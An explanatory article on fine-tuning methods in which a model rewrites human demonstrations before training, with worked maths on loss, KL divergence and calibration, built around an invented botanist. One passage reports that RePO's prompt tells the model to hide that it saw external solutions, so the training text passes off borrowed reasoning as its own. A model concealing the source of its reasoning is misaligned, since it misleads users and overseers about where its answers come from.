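# Rewriting Human Demonstrations in a Model's Own Words Before Fine-Tuning

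## What fine-tuning on demonstrations does, and what on-policy means

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a language model that already produces fluent text to imitate chosen answers. Each training example, called a demonstration, pairs a prompt with an answer, usually one that a person wrote. SFT can teach a model to follow instructions in general, or to do one job well, such as calling software tools. It also tends to damage abilities the model already had, which researchers call forgetting. To remedy this, Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, proposed having the model restate each answer in its own words and then training it on the restatements. They named the method self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), but a different method from 2026 has the same name, so "self-rewriting" is a clearer name.

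In an invented demonstration, the prompt asks for a short biography of Agnes Tolvik, an obscure (and fictional) Norwegian botanist. The human-written answer includes the sentence "It was in Røros that Tolvik first saw the light of day." Before fine-tuning, the model reliably gives Tolvik's nationality and her field, alpine mosses, but not her birthplace. The sentence states her birthplace without a hedge such as "probably" or "according to one source".

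### The loss, perplexity and KL divergence

A language model takes in text and outputs a probability for every token that could come next, a token being a word or a piece of one. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps, which Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, write out as follows:

p(answer | prompt) = p(token 1 | prompt) × p(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × p(token 3 | prompt, tokens 1 and 2) × …

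The SFT loss, the number that training pushes down, is the negative logarithm of this product:

SFT loss = −log p(demonstrated answer | prompt)

The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so each token adds its own penalty. With natural logarithms, a token at probability 0.9 adds 0.11 and a token at 0.01 adds 4.61. Suppose the Tolvik sentence is ten tokens long, and the model gives each of the nine tokens of phrasing a probability of 0.2, since it would rarely write "first saw the light of day" unprompted, and gives "Røros" 0.01. The loss is 9 × 1.61 + 4.61, or 19.1. The loss depends only on each token's probability, regardless of why the token was improbable. An unusual turn of phrase and an unfamiliar town both raise it, and training makes both more likely.

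Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token. Here the loss is 19.1 over 10 tokens, so the average is 1.91 and the perplexity is e^1.91, or about 6.7. On average, the model was as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 6.7 equally likely ones. Text in a style that the model tends to produce has a lower perplexity.

While perplexity scores one text, KL divergence compares two whole distributions:

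KL(P ‖ Q) = sum over all outcomes of P(outcome) × log [P(outcome) / Q(outcome)]

The KL divergence KL(P ‖ Q) is zero when P and Q are identical, and it grows when Q gives little probability to outcomes that P makes likely. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Suppose P is the model's distribution for Tolvik's birthplace when the prompt also contains the person's answer, with 0.98 on Røros and 0.02 on all other towns together. Q is its distribution without that answer, with 0.01 on Røros and 0.99 elsewhere. Then KL(P ‖ Q) is 4.42 nats, while KL(Q ‖ P) is 3.82, so the order matters. The divergence is much smaller for a choice of phrasing. If the model gives "studied" 0.6 and "worked on" 0.4 with the answer in its prompt, and 0.7 and 0.3 without it, KL(P ‖ Q) is 0.02 nats.

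*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) shows that the SFT loss, averaged over answers from a given source, equals KL(source ‖ model) plus a constant that training cannot change. Minimising the loss therefore makes the model answer more like the people who wrote the answers, in phrasing as well as content. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) measures how far such training has moved a model by computing the KL divergence between the original model and the fine-tuned one.

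### On-policy and off-policy text

In reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward, a policy is a system's rule for choosing its next action. A language model's policy is its distribution over next tokens. Text is on-policy when the current model produced it from the prompt alone, and off-policy when it came from anywhere else. Zhao and colleagues count human demonstrations, other models' outputs and replayed text from earlier versions of the same model as off-policy. Suppose that before fine-tuning the model answers the birthplace question with Oslo 55 times in 100, with Bergen 30 times and with Røros once. On-policy text will contain the towns in those proportions, whereas the demonstration always contains Røros. On-policy training also takes more compute because the model has to keep generating text throughout training, as *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) notes.

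Self-rewriting falls somewhere between the two, and the formulas show where:

On-policy answer: a sample from p(answer | prompt)

Self-rewrite: a sample from p(answer | prompt, reference answer)

The reference answer is the demonstration's original answer, which Yang and colleagues put into the prompt as a guide. The same model supplies the probabilities in both lines, so a rewrite tends to have that model's phrasing. But the rewrite is not on-policy, because the prompt included the reference answer, which will be missing when a user asks the same question.

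That input can help a great deal. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) tested an open model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, on tasks that required the right software call. It solved 42% of them from the prompt alone and 100% with a matching demonstration in the prompt. The team read 50 of the model's written-out chains of reasoning, found them all valid, and concluded that the model was reconstructing a solution rather than just copying one. This is plausible for tool use, where the prompt includes the tool's documentation. But a model can't reason its way to the answer "Røros", so if it writes that with the reference answer in its prompt, it has copied it.

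The same experiment gives a rough idea of how close to on-policy such answers are. A truly on-policy source would be zero nats away from the original model. The model with a demonstration in its prompt was 0.68 nats away, and a model trained on the demonstrations with SFT was 1.26 nats away.

During training, the prompt no longer includes the reference answer, and the loss is −log p(rewrite | prompt). Suppose the rewrite of the Tolvik sentence is also ten tokens long, and the model gives each token of its own phrasing a probability of 0.6, while the birthplace, "Røros", stays at 0.01. The total loss falls from 19.1 to 9.2 and the perplexity from 6.7 to 2.5, but the loss on "Røros" doesn't change, so its share of the total rises from a quarter to half. A rewrite can therefore have low perplexity and still contain a token that the model had almost no basis for producing.

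On-policy self-distillation, the other method with the name SDFT, keeps the text itself on-policy. The model answers from the prompt alone, in the role of student. A copy that also has the reference answer, the teacher, supplies its own distribution at every token of the student's answer. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, write the loss as the sum, over those tokens, of

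KL( p(next token | prompt, answer so far) ‖ p(next token | prompt, reference answer, answer so far) )

The student never trains on the person's text, but it still gets the person's information through the teacher. When the student's answer reaches "Tolvik was born in", the teacher gives "Røros" a probability of 0.98.

Self-rewritten text also becomes more off-policy during fine-tuning, because the initial model writes all of it before training starts and every training step moves the model further from the one that wrote it. The same happens to answers that the model produced from the prompt alone. Chen and colleagues found that SFT on correct answers from the initial model was not enough to prevent forgetting, but that having the model regenerate its answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced forgetting substantially.

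Fresh text is not always better, though. In *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained student models under separate teacher models, using either fresh answers or a fixed set from the initial student. The fixed set gave higher accuracy on competition mathematics in 14 of 17 teacher–student pairs. Its advantage tended to shrink the more the teacher and student favoured the same tokens (a correlation of −0.73). This is weak evidence that outdated text is harmless in self-rewriting, because a model and a copy of itself are presumably quite alike, and the main outcome was mathematical accuracy, not forgetting.

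### Wording, facts and certainty

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stick to What You Know* that fine-tuning answers show a model how to answer, require it to state particular facts and shape how confidently it presents its claims. It helps to treat a demonstration's wording, facts and expressed certainty as separable. The Tolvik sentence can change in any of these three ways.

| Version of the sentence | Wording | Birthplace given | Certainty |
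|---|---|---|---|
| "It was in Røros that Tolvik first saw the light of day." | the person's | Røros | full |
| "Tolvik was born in Røros." | the model's | Røros | full |
| "Tolvik may have been born in Røros, but I am not sure." | the model's | Røros | low |
| "I do not know where Tolvik was born." | the model's | none | admits ignorance |

The second row is a faithful paraphrase, which means it changes only the wording. A restatement that dropped Røros or added "may have been" would no longer be equivalent to the original. Producing the third or fourth row takes a deliberate edit and a way to find out which facts the model lacks.

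An unknown fact is a claim that the model cannot reliably produce when asked about it before fine-tuning. Researchers identify such claims by questioning the model repeatedly, though their tests differ. Becker and colleagues had another model write five questions about each claim and sampled two answers to each question. A claim counted as known if at least two questions drew a supporting answer and no more than two drew a contradicting one. In a public set of crowd-sourced conversations, a model with four billion parameters knew 79.4% of the claims that depended on knowledge by this test, which left about one in five unknown. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, used only facts that the model got right under every one of several prompts and facts that it never got right.

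### Fabrication, lost facts and honesty

Training on unknown facts can cause different kinds of errors that the literature calls by the same name, hallucination. A fabrication is a false specific claim about something the model never knew. For instance, after fine-tuning on biographies like Tolvik's, a model with no information about another obscure botanist might say she was born in Lillehammer. A lost fact is a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning, such as giving Aarhus as Niels Bohr's birthplace when it used to give Copenhagen. Kaplan and colleagues reserve "hallucination" for lost facts, while Becker and colleagues apply it to any claim that contradicts real-world facts, so the rates in the two papers measure different things.

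Errors can also be divided by cause. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) separates errors a model makes because it lacks the answer from errors it makes even though it answers correctly under a similar prompt. Adding an instruction to be factual and precise corrected 9% to 51% of the errors made despite knowledge, depending on the model and setting, but at most about 3% of those made from ignorance. Fabrications are errors of ignorance. A lost fact could be either kind, since fine-tuning may have erased the answer or only made it harder to elicit.

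Definitions of honesty vary too. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reduces them to two requirements: a model should recognise what it does and does not know, and it should express what it knows faithfully. *BeHonest* (2024), a set of honesty tests, likewise requires a model to answer questions when it knows the answer and admit when it does not. Put simply, honesty is saying what one believes to be true and admitting what one does not know. The usual way to measure what a model believes is to sample its answers repeatedly and see which ones it gives consistently.

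By this standard, honesty is different from accuracy. Before fine-tuning, "I do not know where Tolvik was born" is an honest output. "Tolvik was born in Røros" is accurate but not honest, because it results from a lucky one-in-a-hundred draw. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) criticises a related problem with scoring by accuracy alone, which gives a confident wrong answer the same mark as a suitably hesitant wrong answer.

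### Calibration

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Here are five invented answers about Tolvik, each with the model's stated confidence.

| Question | Stated confidence | Correct? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | 0.95 | yes | 0.0025 |
| Field of study | 0.90 | yes | 0.0100 |
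| Birthplace | 0.95 | no | 0.9025 |
| Year of death | 0.90 | no | 0.8100 |
| University | 0.30 | yes | 0.4900 |

The overconfidence gap is mean confidence minus accuracy: 0.80 − 0.60 = +0.20. A positive value means overconfidence.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. The last column sums to 2.215, which gives a score of 2.215 / 5 = 0.443.

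Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages these differences, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. With five bins of width 0.2, four answers fall in the top bin. Their mean confidence is 0.925 and their accuracy is 0.5, so the bin contributes 4/5 × 0.425 = 0.34. The university answer is alone in its bin and contributes 1/5 × 0.70 = 0.14, so the ECE is 0.34 + 0.14 = 0.48.

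ECE is more than twice the overconfidence gap here because, in the gap, the underconfident university answer offsets the overconfident ones. Li and colleagues warn that ECE is sensitive to bin width, and using a single bin here would reduce it to 0.20. ECE also doesn't measure whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that gave all five answers a confidence of 0.6 would have an ECE and a gap of zero, but its confidence wouldn't indicate which answers to trust. Its Brier score would be 0.24. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means roughly that a model gets its best expected score by reporting the true probability for each answer. ECE is not a proper scoring rule, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as one.

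The right confidence also depends on what is in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues set the target confidence to the model's success rate when it answers from the prompt alone, which they estimate by sampling several answers and counting the correct ones. For Tolvik's birthplace, that rate is 0.01 before fine-tuning. With the reference answer in the prompt, it is 0.98, so a stated confidence of 0.95 would be about right.

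## How a model rewrites a demonstration

A rewriting method takes a prompt and a reference answer and produces new text for the model to train on. The methods differ in whether they give the model the reference answer while it writes and in how they handle bad rewrites. Some newer methods instead keep an existing answer and soften the training target at each token.

### Self-rewriting

Yang and colleagues trace forgetting to the gap between the answers in a dataset and the answers the model would produce itself, so they change the answers before training starts. They handle each demonstration in four steps:

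1. Put the instruction and the reference answer into a fixed prompt that tells the model: "Using the reference answer as a guide, write your own response."
2. Sample one rewrite from the model.
3. Check the rewrite. In a maths problem, this means extracting its final answer and comparing it with the reference's. If they differ, keep the original answer.
4. Fine-tune on the result, without the reference answer in the prompt.

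As formulas, steps 3 and 4 are:

training answer = the rewrite if it passes the check, otherwise the reference answer

loss = −log p(training answer | prompt)

The loss is the ordinary SFT loss, applied to the rewritten demonstration. The rewriting prompt is the same for almost every task, though the maths version adds "Let's think step by step". Changing the instruction to "Refer to the reference answer" had little effect on the results.

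For the Tolvik biography, the model might rewrite "It was in Røros that Tolvik first saw the light of day" as "Tolvik was born in Røros." A biography has no final answer for step 3 to extract. Yang and colleagues mention "simple heuristics" for judging rewrites but describe only the one for maths. If the model wrote "Tolvik was born in Røros in 1871" when the reference answer gave no year, the maths check couldn't catch the addition.

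Yang and colleagues' published examples show that this does happen. One reference answer names three types of machine learning in a single sentence, and the rewrite adds a definition and several applications for each. Those additions are accurate, but the rewrite of an answer about slicing in Python, which extracts part of a list, contains two errors. It describes `a[-2]` as the last two elements, when it is only the second-to-last, and `a[1:3:2]` as the elements at indices 1, 3 and 5, when it contains only the element at index 1. The reference answer had included the rule that excludes index 3.

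A rewrite can also repeat errors in the reference answer. In a task that involves sorting places into countries, states and cities, both the reference answer and the rewrite list Tennessee as a city.

### Trying without the reference answer first

If a model can already solve a problem, it doesn't need to see the reference answer. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, therefore show it only where the model fails alone. Their procedure for each maths problem is:

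1. The model answers ten times from the prompt alone. If any solution is correct, a random correct one becomes the training answer.
2. If all ten are wrong, the model sees the expert's solution and tries ten more times. The prompt tells it to solve the problem "in your own way, not by copying". Again, a random correct solution becomes the training answer.
3. If those fail too, the expert's solution stays in the dataset.

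The training text is a mixture of answers the model writes from the prompt alone, answers it writes when also given the reference answer, and answers written by the expert. The model's answers are kept only if they pass a correctness check. Zhao and colleagues applied this method to about 48,000 problems with two models.

| Model | Solved alone | Solved with the reference | Expert's text kept |
|---|---|---|---|
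| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 59.9% | 24.2% | 15.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 56.1% | 34.0% | 9.8% |

Qwen still failed on 40% of the problems it could not solve alone when given the solution in its prompt and ten tries, compared with 22% for Llama. Zhao and colleagues suspect that Qwen, which has had no instruction tuning, is worse at following the rewriting prompt.

One correct answer in ten is weak evidence of knowledge. If the prompt were simply "Where was Tolvik born?", a model that answers "Røros" 1% of the time would have about a 10% chance of giving that answer at least once in ten tries. The procedure would then record a lucky guess as the model's own solution. Lucky guesses are less likely in maths, where a correct answer usually takes several correct steps.

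Zhao and colleagues also measured the probability the model assigned to each text, given only the prompt. On the problems that Qwen solved alone, the average log-probability was −184 for the expert's solutions and −83 for Qwen's own, a 55% reduction in loss. On the problems that it solved with the reference, the averages were −281 for the expert's solutions and −259 for the rewrites, an 8% reduction. For Llama, the reductions were 34% and 11%. These log-probabilities seem to be totals for whole answers, so length affects them, and the problems in the second group are harder. Still, the results suggest that a rewrite made using the reference can remain almost as improbable under the model as the expert's text.

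To correct for the remaining gap, Zhao and colleagues combine rewriting with dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), an earlier method that multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model currently gives that token. Improbable tokens therefore have little influence, which could be a serious drawback for learning facts. "Røros", at probability 0.01, would contribute 0.05 to the loss instead of 4.61, and the model would hardly learn the birthplace.

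The table gives average accuracy on five maths tests, in per cent.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7 | 15.4 |
| SFT on the expert's text | 23.2 | 11.4 |
| SFT after rewriting | 30.3 | 19.1 |
| DFT on the expert's text | 36.6 | 22.5 |
| DFT after rewriting | 42.0 | 24.1 |

Rewriting helped in every case, and for Llama it turned a loss from SFT into a gain. But DFT helped more than rewriting did, and rewriting added only 1.5 points to DFT for Llama. With DFT on Qwen, replacing only the demonstrations for problems the model solved alone gave 38.8%, and replacing only those for problems it solved with the reference gave 38.4%. So the guided rewrites contributed about as much as the model's own solutions, though they covered fewer than half as many problems. All five tests were in maths, so the experiment doesn't measure forgetting in other areas.

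### Training the rewriter

Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* that rewriting with a fixed instruction produces text from the wrong distribution. The model writes text that is likely given the original prompt, the reference answer and the instruction to rewrite, but fine-tuning goes smoothly only if the text is likely given the original prompt alone. Fixed instructions can also leave traces in the rewrites. Two that Yang and colleagues publish open with "Here is the response:" and "I classify the following as:".

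Wang and colleagues instead train the rewriter by reinforcement learning. Their rewriter is the original model plus a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter, which are the only weights that change. It writes ten candidate rewrites of each reference answer, and each receives a reward:

reward = task × (1 + a × likelihood + b × diversity)

The constants a and b set the weight of each bonus, and the three scores work as follows:

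- Task is 1 if the final answer is correct and a separate language model judges the reasoning to be sound. Otherwise it is 0, so the whole reward is 0.
- Likelihood depends on the average loss per token that the original model assigns to the rewrite, given only the prompt. The score is 1 / (1 + e^z), where z is the number of standard deviations by which this loss exceeds the average for the candidates that passed the task check. A rewrite one standard deviation below the average scores 0.73, and one that is one above scores 0.27.
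- Diversity is the amount by which a candidate increases the average difference in meaning among the passing candidates. It discourages the rewriter from settling on one template.

The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), makes candidates with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. Wang and colleagues trained the rewriter on 50,000 maths problems, then had it rewrite the solutions to another 50,000, once each. When a rewrite failed the task check, they kept the original solution. They then ran ordinary SFT on the resulting set of solutions.

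They compared this method with the earlier ones, using the same task check for all. Each cell below gives the average percentage accuracy on maths tests, then on general tests without maths.

| Training text | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 12.4 / 27.3 | 18.9 / 45.2 | 10.6 / 40.5 |
| Original solutions | 15.4 / 22.6 | 21.8 / 37.3 | 16.4 / 32.8 |
| Self-rewriting | 13.8 / 23.8 | 19.8 / 40.3 | 13.8 / 35.4 |
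| Mind the Gap | 12.9 / 24.4 | 20.3 / 40.4 | 14.6 / 34.4 |
| Trained rewriter | 15.1 / 25.9 | 21.1 / 43.2 | 16.5 / 37.6 |

The two fixed-prompt methods reduced forgetting but lost much of the gain in maths. The trained rewriter kept most or all of that gain and reduced forgetting more than either of them. More of its rewrites passed the task check (60% to 77%, depending on the model, compared with 53% to 69% for self-rewriting). The remaining 31% to 47% of the "self-rewritten" dataset was therefore the original text.

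The likelihood score seems to account for most of the reduction in forgetting. When Wang and colleagues removed it for the 3B model, general accuracy fell from 43.1% to 39.4%, slightly below the figure for self-rewriting, although the pass rate hardly changed. Using only the task check as the reward gave the highest pass rate, 78%, and the lowest general accuracy, 39.2%. Dropping the failed cases instead of keeping their original solutions raised general accuracy by half a point and lowered maths accuracy by 0.8 points.

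However, a text can score well on likelihood without being a better explanation. For a problem about base-8 numbers, Wang and colleagues report a loss of about 0.74 for the original solution, 0.63 for a fixed-prompt rewrite and 0.44 for the trained rewriter's version. The trained rewriter's version is the longest of the three, and its "Step 1: Understand the problem" only restates the question, although they credit its low loss partly to keeping only the essential steps. Padding like this lowers the average loss because it is easy to predict. The ten-token Tolvik rewrite has an average loss of 0.92 per token. Adding 20 tokens of filler, each at probability 0.9, would lower the average to 0.38, but "Røros" would be no more familiar to the model.

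Changing the fact would also lower the average loss of the ten-token version. Replacing "Røros" with "Oslo", which the model gives a probability of 0.55, would reduce it from 0.92 to 0.52. In maths, the task check gives such a rewrite no reward. Without a comparable check for biographies, the same reward would favour common guesses over correct but obscure facts.

### Rephrasing inside reinforcement learning

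Reinforcement learning on a model's own answers has a different weakness, which is that the model learns nothing from a problem it always gets wrong. GRPO scores each answer by its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If a model gives eight wrong answers to a prompt, all with reward 0, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. *RePO* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses rephrasing to address this. For each prompt, the current model writes eight answers on its own and a ninth with a reference solution added to the prompt. If the share of failures among the eight reaches a set threshold, the ninth answer replaces the one with the lowest reward. The model then trains on the resulting group with ordinary GRPO.

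Suppose all eight answers are wrong and the rephrased one is correct. After the swap, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The rephrased answer has an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others has −0.38, so training moves the model towards the rephrased solution. The swap rule doesn't require the rephrased answer to be correct, but if it is also wrong, all the advantages remain zero.

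The reference solutions here come from stronger models rather than people. The rephrasing prompt requires the model to write a complete reasoning process in its own style and not to "mention, reference, acknowledge, or hint at having seen any external guidance", so the resulting text presents borrowed reasoning as the model's own.

Xia and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3-8B, on 11,000 graduate-level questions and tested it on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. RePO raised its accuracy from 58.1% to 61.8%, while ordinary GRPO reached 59.2%. LUFFY, an earlier method that inserts the stronger model's text unchanged, lowered accuracy to 49.8%. In a separate experiment on financial data, SFT raised a finance score from 30.0% to 39.5% but cut accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition from 75.1% to 41.7%. With RePO, the finance score rose to 68.1% and mathematics accuracy fell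 only to 69.2%.

The 2.6-point gap between RePO and GRPO on GPQA is the clearest measure of what the rephrased answers add. The finance comparison is harder to interpret because SFT and RePO differ in far more than wording. The comparison with LUFFY comes closest to testing rephrasing against verbatim insertion, but Xia and colleagues ran LUFFY in separate code. In another experiment, on hard maths problems, LUFFY's accuracy fell to almost zero on all six tests, which suggests that its training had failed completely.

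### Soft targets on the original answer

At each position in a demonstration, SFT sets a target probability of 1 for the token in the answer and 0 for every other token, so reasonable alternatives count as completely wrong. Rewriting addresses this by replacing the demonstration with text the model is more likely to produce. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, An and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original text and changes the target instead.

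Their method, Gold-Conditioned Distillation (GCD), has a teacher and a student that start as the same model. The teacher's prompt contains the reference answer and a request to repeat it, while the student's contains only the original question. Both then go through the reference answer token by token, and the student learns to match the teacher's distribution at each position. The loss is the average, over the tokens of the reference answer, of

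KL( p_teacher(next token | prompt, reference answer, reference answer so far) ‖ p_student(next token | prompt, reference answer so far) )

Neither model generates any text, so there are no new claims to check. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's. After each update, the new teacher weights are 99% the old teacher weights and 1% the student's.

In the Tolvik sentence, the target after "It was in" would be nearly the same as in SFT, because a teacher given the reference answer assigns "Røros" a probability of about 0.98. After "Tolvik first", the teacher might assign some probability to "drew" as well as "saw", since "first drew breath" would also fit. GCD therefore trains the model less strongly to copy the phrasing, but almost as strongly to state the fact.

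Zhu and colleagues looked at positions where the teacher was unsure of the original token, many of which involved near-synonyms such as "weight" and "mass". Before training, the student gave the original token an average probability of 0.10. SFT raised this to 0.94 and GCD raised it to 0.86. GCD's result was much closer to SFT's than to its target, the initial teacher's probability of 0.55. They attribute GCD's result to the teacher drifting towards the student during training.

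GCD was modestly more accurate than SFT, by an average of 0.6 to 1.8 points across tool use and three sets of science questions, depending on the model. The largest gains were in tool use, at about 6 points for two Qwen models over five runs each. After training on tool use, GCD's average scores on general tests were at most 0.8 points higher than SFT's, so it did little to reduce forgetting.

They also trained three models on 400 questions about news events from after the models' training data ended. Before this training, each model answered at most 1.5% of the test questions correctly. Afterward, the models scored 38% to 46% with GCD and 36% to 48% with SFT, with GCD ahead on two of the three. For the smallest model, the score on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, fell from 58.6 to 36.8 with SFT and 36.5 with GCD. GCD's softer targets did not reduce the drop, as one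 would expect if the two methods' targets are nearly the same for facts.

### On-policy self-distillation

Shenfeld and colleagues also use a teacher that sees the reference answer, but they apply it to text the student writes from the question alone. The teacher's prompt contains the question and the demonstration, and ends with "Now answer with a response of your own, including the thinking process". At each training step, the student writes one answer and learns from the teacher's next-token distributions at each position in it. The teacher's weights then move slightly towards the student's, as in GCD.

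The loss is the KL divergence given earlier for this method, called a reverse KL because the student's distribution comes first. For whole answers, it equals the average, over answers that the student writes, of

log [ p_student(answer | prompt) / p_teacher(answer | prompt, reference answer) ]

Shenfeld and colleagues derive the method with this loss, but they found that forward KL, with the teacher's distribution first, worked best in practice. The student writes the text with either loss.

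The choice matters a great deal for unknown facts. When the student's answer reaches "Tolvik was born in", the student gives "Røros" 0.01 and the teacher gives it 0.98. A model computes probabilities from raw scores called logits, and the gradient of the loss determines how hard training pushes on each one. Under forward KL, the push on the logit for "Røros" is the difference between the two probabilities, 0.97. Under reverse KL, it is

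0.01 × | log(0.01 / 0.98) − 3.82 | = 0.08

where 3.82 is the reverse KL at that position, counting all other towns as one outcome. The push is about 12 times weaker because reverse KL weights each token by the student's own probability. Results from Zhu and colleagues fit this calculation. When they switched GCD from forward to reverse KL, accuracy on the news questions fell from 38% to 11%, while accuracy on tool use, where the model already had some ability, fell only from 66% to 56%.

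The teacher has to change slowly. Shenfeld and colleagues found that a frozen teacher gave worse results because it didn't reflect what the student had learned, while using the current student as the teacher made training unstable. They also report that the method takes about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as long. The student also sometimes learns to begin answers with phrases such as "Based on the text...", even though its prompt contains no such text. Ignoring the loss on the first few tokens mostly fixes this.

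A mistake early in the student's answer can also make the teacher's guidance less useful. If the student writes "Tolvik was born in Oslo, where she", the teacher has to predict the rest of a sentence that contradicts the reference answer. Zhu and colleagues give this as a reason the method scored only 6% to 10% on their news questions, far below what Shenfeld and colleagues report for other recent events.

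Yang's and Shenfeld's methods are both called SDFT, so a result reported for SDFT could come from either. Wang and colleagues use the name for Yang's method, which trains on a fixed set of rewrites, while Zhu and colleagues use it for Shenfeld's, which trains on fresh answers from the student. Shenfeld and colleagues compared the two approaches on tool use and found that training on teacher-written text worked better than SFT but worse than on-policy self-distillation.

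### What the checks miss

| Method | Who writes the training text | Does the writer see the reference? | When the text is refreshed | Check on the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | the demonstration's author | – | never | none |
| Self-rewriting | the initial model | yes | never | final answer, in maths |
| Mind the Gap | the initial model, or the expert if it fails | only after ten failed attempts | never | final answer |
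| Trained rewriter | the initial model with an adapter | yes | never | final answer, then a model's judgement of the reasoning |
| RePO | the current model | for one answer in the group, on hard problems | every step | reward for a correct answer |
| GCD | the demonstration's author | – | never, though the soft targets change | none |
| On-policy self-distillation | the current student | no, only the teacher does | every step | none |

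Matching the final answer works best when a problem has one short answer that is hard to reach by accident. Even then, it doesn't test the steps, so a solution with two errors that cancel out would pass. Wang and colleagues add a judge to catch such cases, but the judge is a language model and can also make mistakes. They acknowledge that an imperfect check could push the rewriter towards whatever is easiest to verify.

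An open-ended reply may have no final answer, and a match on one detail is little evidence that the others match. A check for "Røros" in the Tolvik biography would accept a rewrite with an invented birth year, a missing university or a new "probably" before her nationality. It would also accept a faithful rewrite, even though the model could not have given the birthplace without the reference answer.

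GCD and on-policy self-distillation avoid faulty rewrites, but they rely on the reference answer being right. If it lists Tennessee as a city, the teacher will too. A fuller check would have to split a reply into separate claims and compare each with the reference answer or another source. Methods that delete facts the model hadn't already learned need a further test to identify those facts.

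## How rewriting affects forgetting

Text that a model finds familiar should change it less, and the gradient of the SFT loss shows why. For each token in the answer, training pushes up that token's logit by an amount proportional to

1 − p(token)

The push on each token is one minus the probability the model gives it. In the person's sentence about Tolvik, the nine tokens of phrasing each have probability 0.2, so together they get a push of 7.2. "Røros", the token that carries the fact, has probability 0.01 and gets 0.99. In the model's rewrite, the phrasing tokens each have probability 0.6, so the push that teaches style halves to 3.6, while the push that teaches the fact stays at 0.99.

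A large push to the weights causes forgetting only if it also changes answers to unrelated prompts, and pushes from style probably do. Habits of phrasing recur across thousands of demonstrations, whereas facts such as birthplaces differ from one biography to the next, so the pushes from phrasing presumably add up. *On-Policy Distillation*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, also describes updates as proportional to how unlikely the model was to produce each token. *MixSD* (2026) uses this idea to explain forgetting, which it defines as the rise in the model's loss on text generated by the original model. It hypothesizes that likely tokens need little change to the weights, while unlikely ones push the weights in directions that disrupt earlier behaviour.

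### Familiarity and style

Early evidence came from Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*. They fine-tuned two chat models, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-13B, on up to 1,000 questions at a time, with answers written by either people or a stronger model. Both chat models predicted the model-written answers much better than the human ones, even when a different model had written them. Training on the model-written answers usually gave better results on the task itself, and often on other tasks too. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, after training on a different task.

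| Trained on | Model | Before training | Human answers | GPT-4's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense questions | Mistral | 41.3% | 25.8% | 46.2% |
| Commonsense questions | Llama | 35.0% | 13.2% | 37.9% |
| Algebra | Mistral | 41.3% | 26.4% | 55.3% |
| Algebra | Llama | 35.0% | 36.0% | 35.0% |
| Coding | Mistral | 41.3% | 36.3% | 31.3% |
| Coding | Llama | 35.0% | 7.1% | 12.5% |

The pattern is strong for commonsense questions and inconsistent elsewhere. GPT-4's answers hardly helped in the last row, where the learning rate was ten times higher than usual. GPT-4 is also better at math than either student model and sets out its reasoning differently, so these comparisons don't separate the effect of familiarity from the effects of quality and detail.

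To isolate the effect of wording, Ren and colleagues had GPT-4 answer each question and then paraphrase its answer, producing two training sets with the same meaning. On algebra, Mistral scored 30.3% after training on the set with a perplexity of 2.10 and 23.1% after training on the set with a perplexity of 4.66. On commonsense questions, Llama scored 65.5% and 65.4%. This is good evidence that wording alone can matter, but the scores measure how well the models learned the task, not what they forgot.

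The team also tested self-rewriting, in which Mistral restated the human answers using two of its own correct solutions as style examples. Discarding rewrites with wrong final answers left 74% of the GSM8K set but only 24% of the algebra set. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 43.4% with the human answers to 51.0% with the rewrites. On algebra, the rewrites gave 19.6%, against 17.4% for human answers to the same problems. The team left Llama out because it could not follow the rewriting instructions well enough.

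Perplexity is an imperfect measure of familiarity. Ren, Chen and Liu (2025), in *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, point out that step-by-step or repetitive text has low perplexity even when the model would seldom write that way unprompted. They propose self-aligned perplexity, which puts one of the model's own answers to another question in the prompt as a sample of its style, then measures the candidate text's perplexity. For Mistral on GSM8K, ordinary perplexity favoured answers that led to 59.2% accuracy over answers that led to 62.7%, and the new measure reversed the order. The practical gain was small, though, because choosing a source of answers this way averaged 64.2% across many tasks, against 63.0% for the average source.

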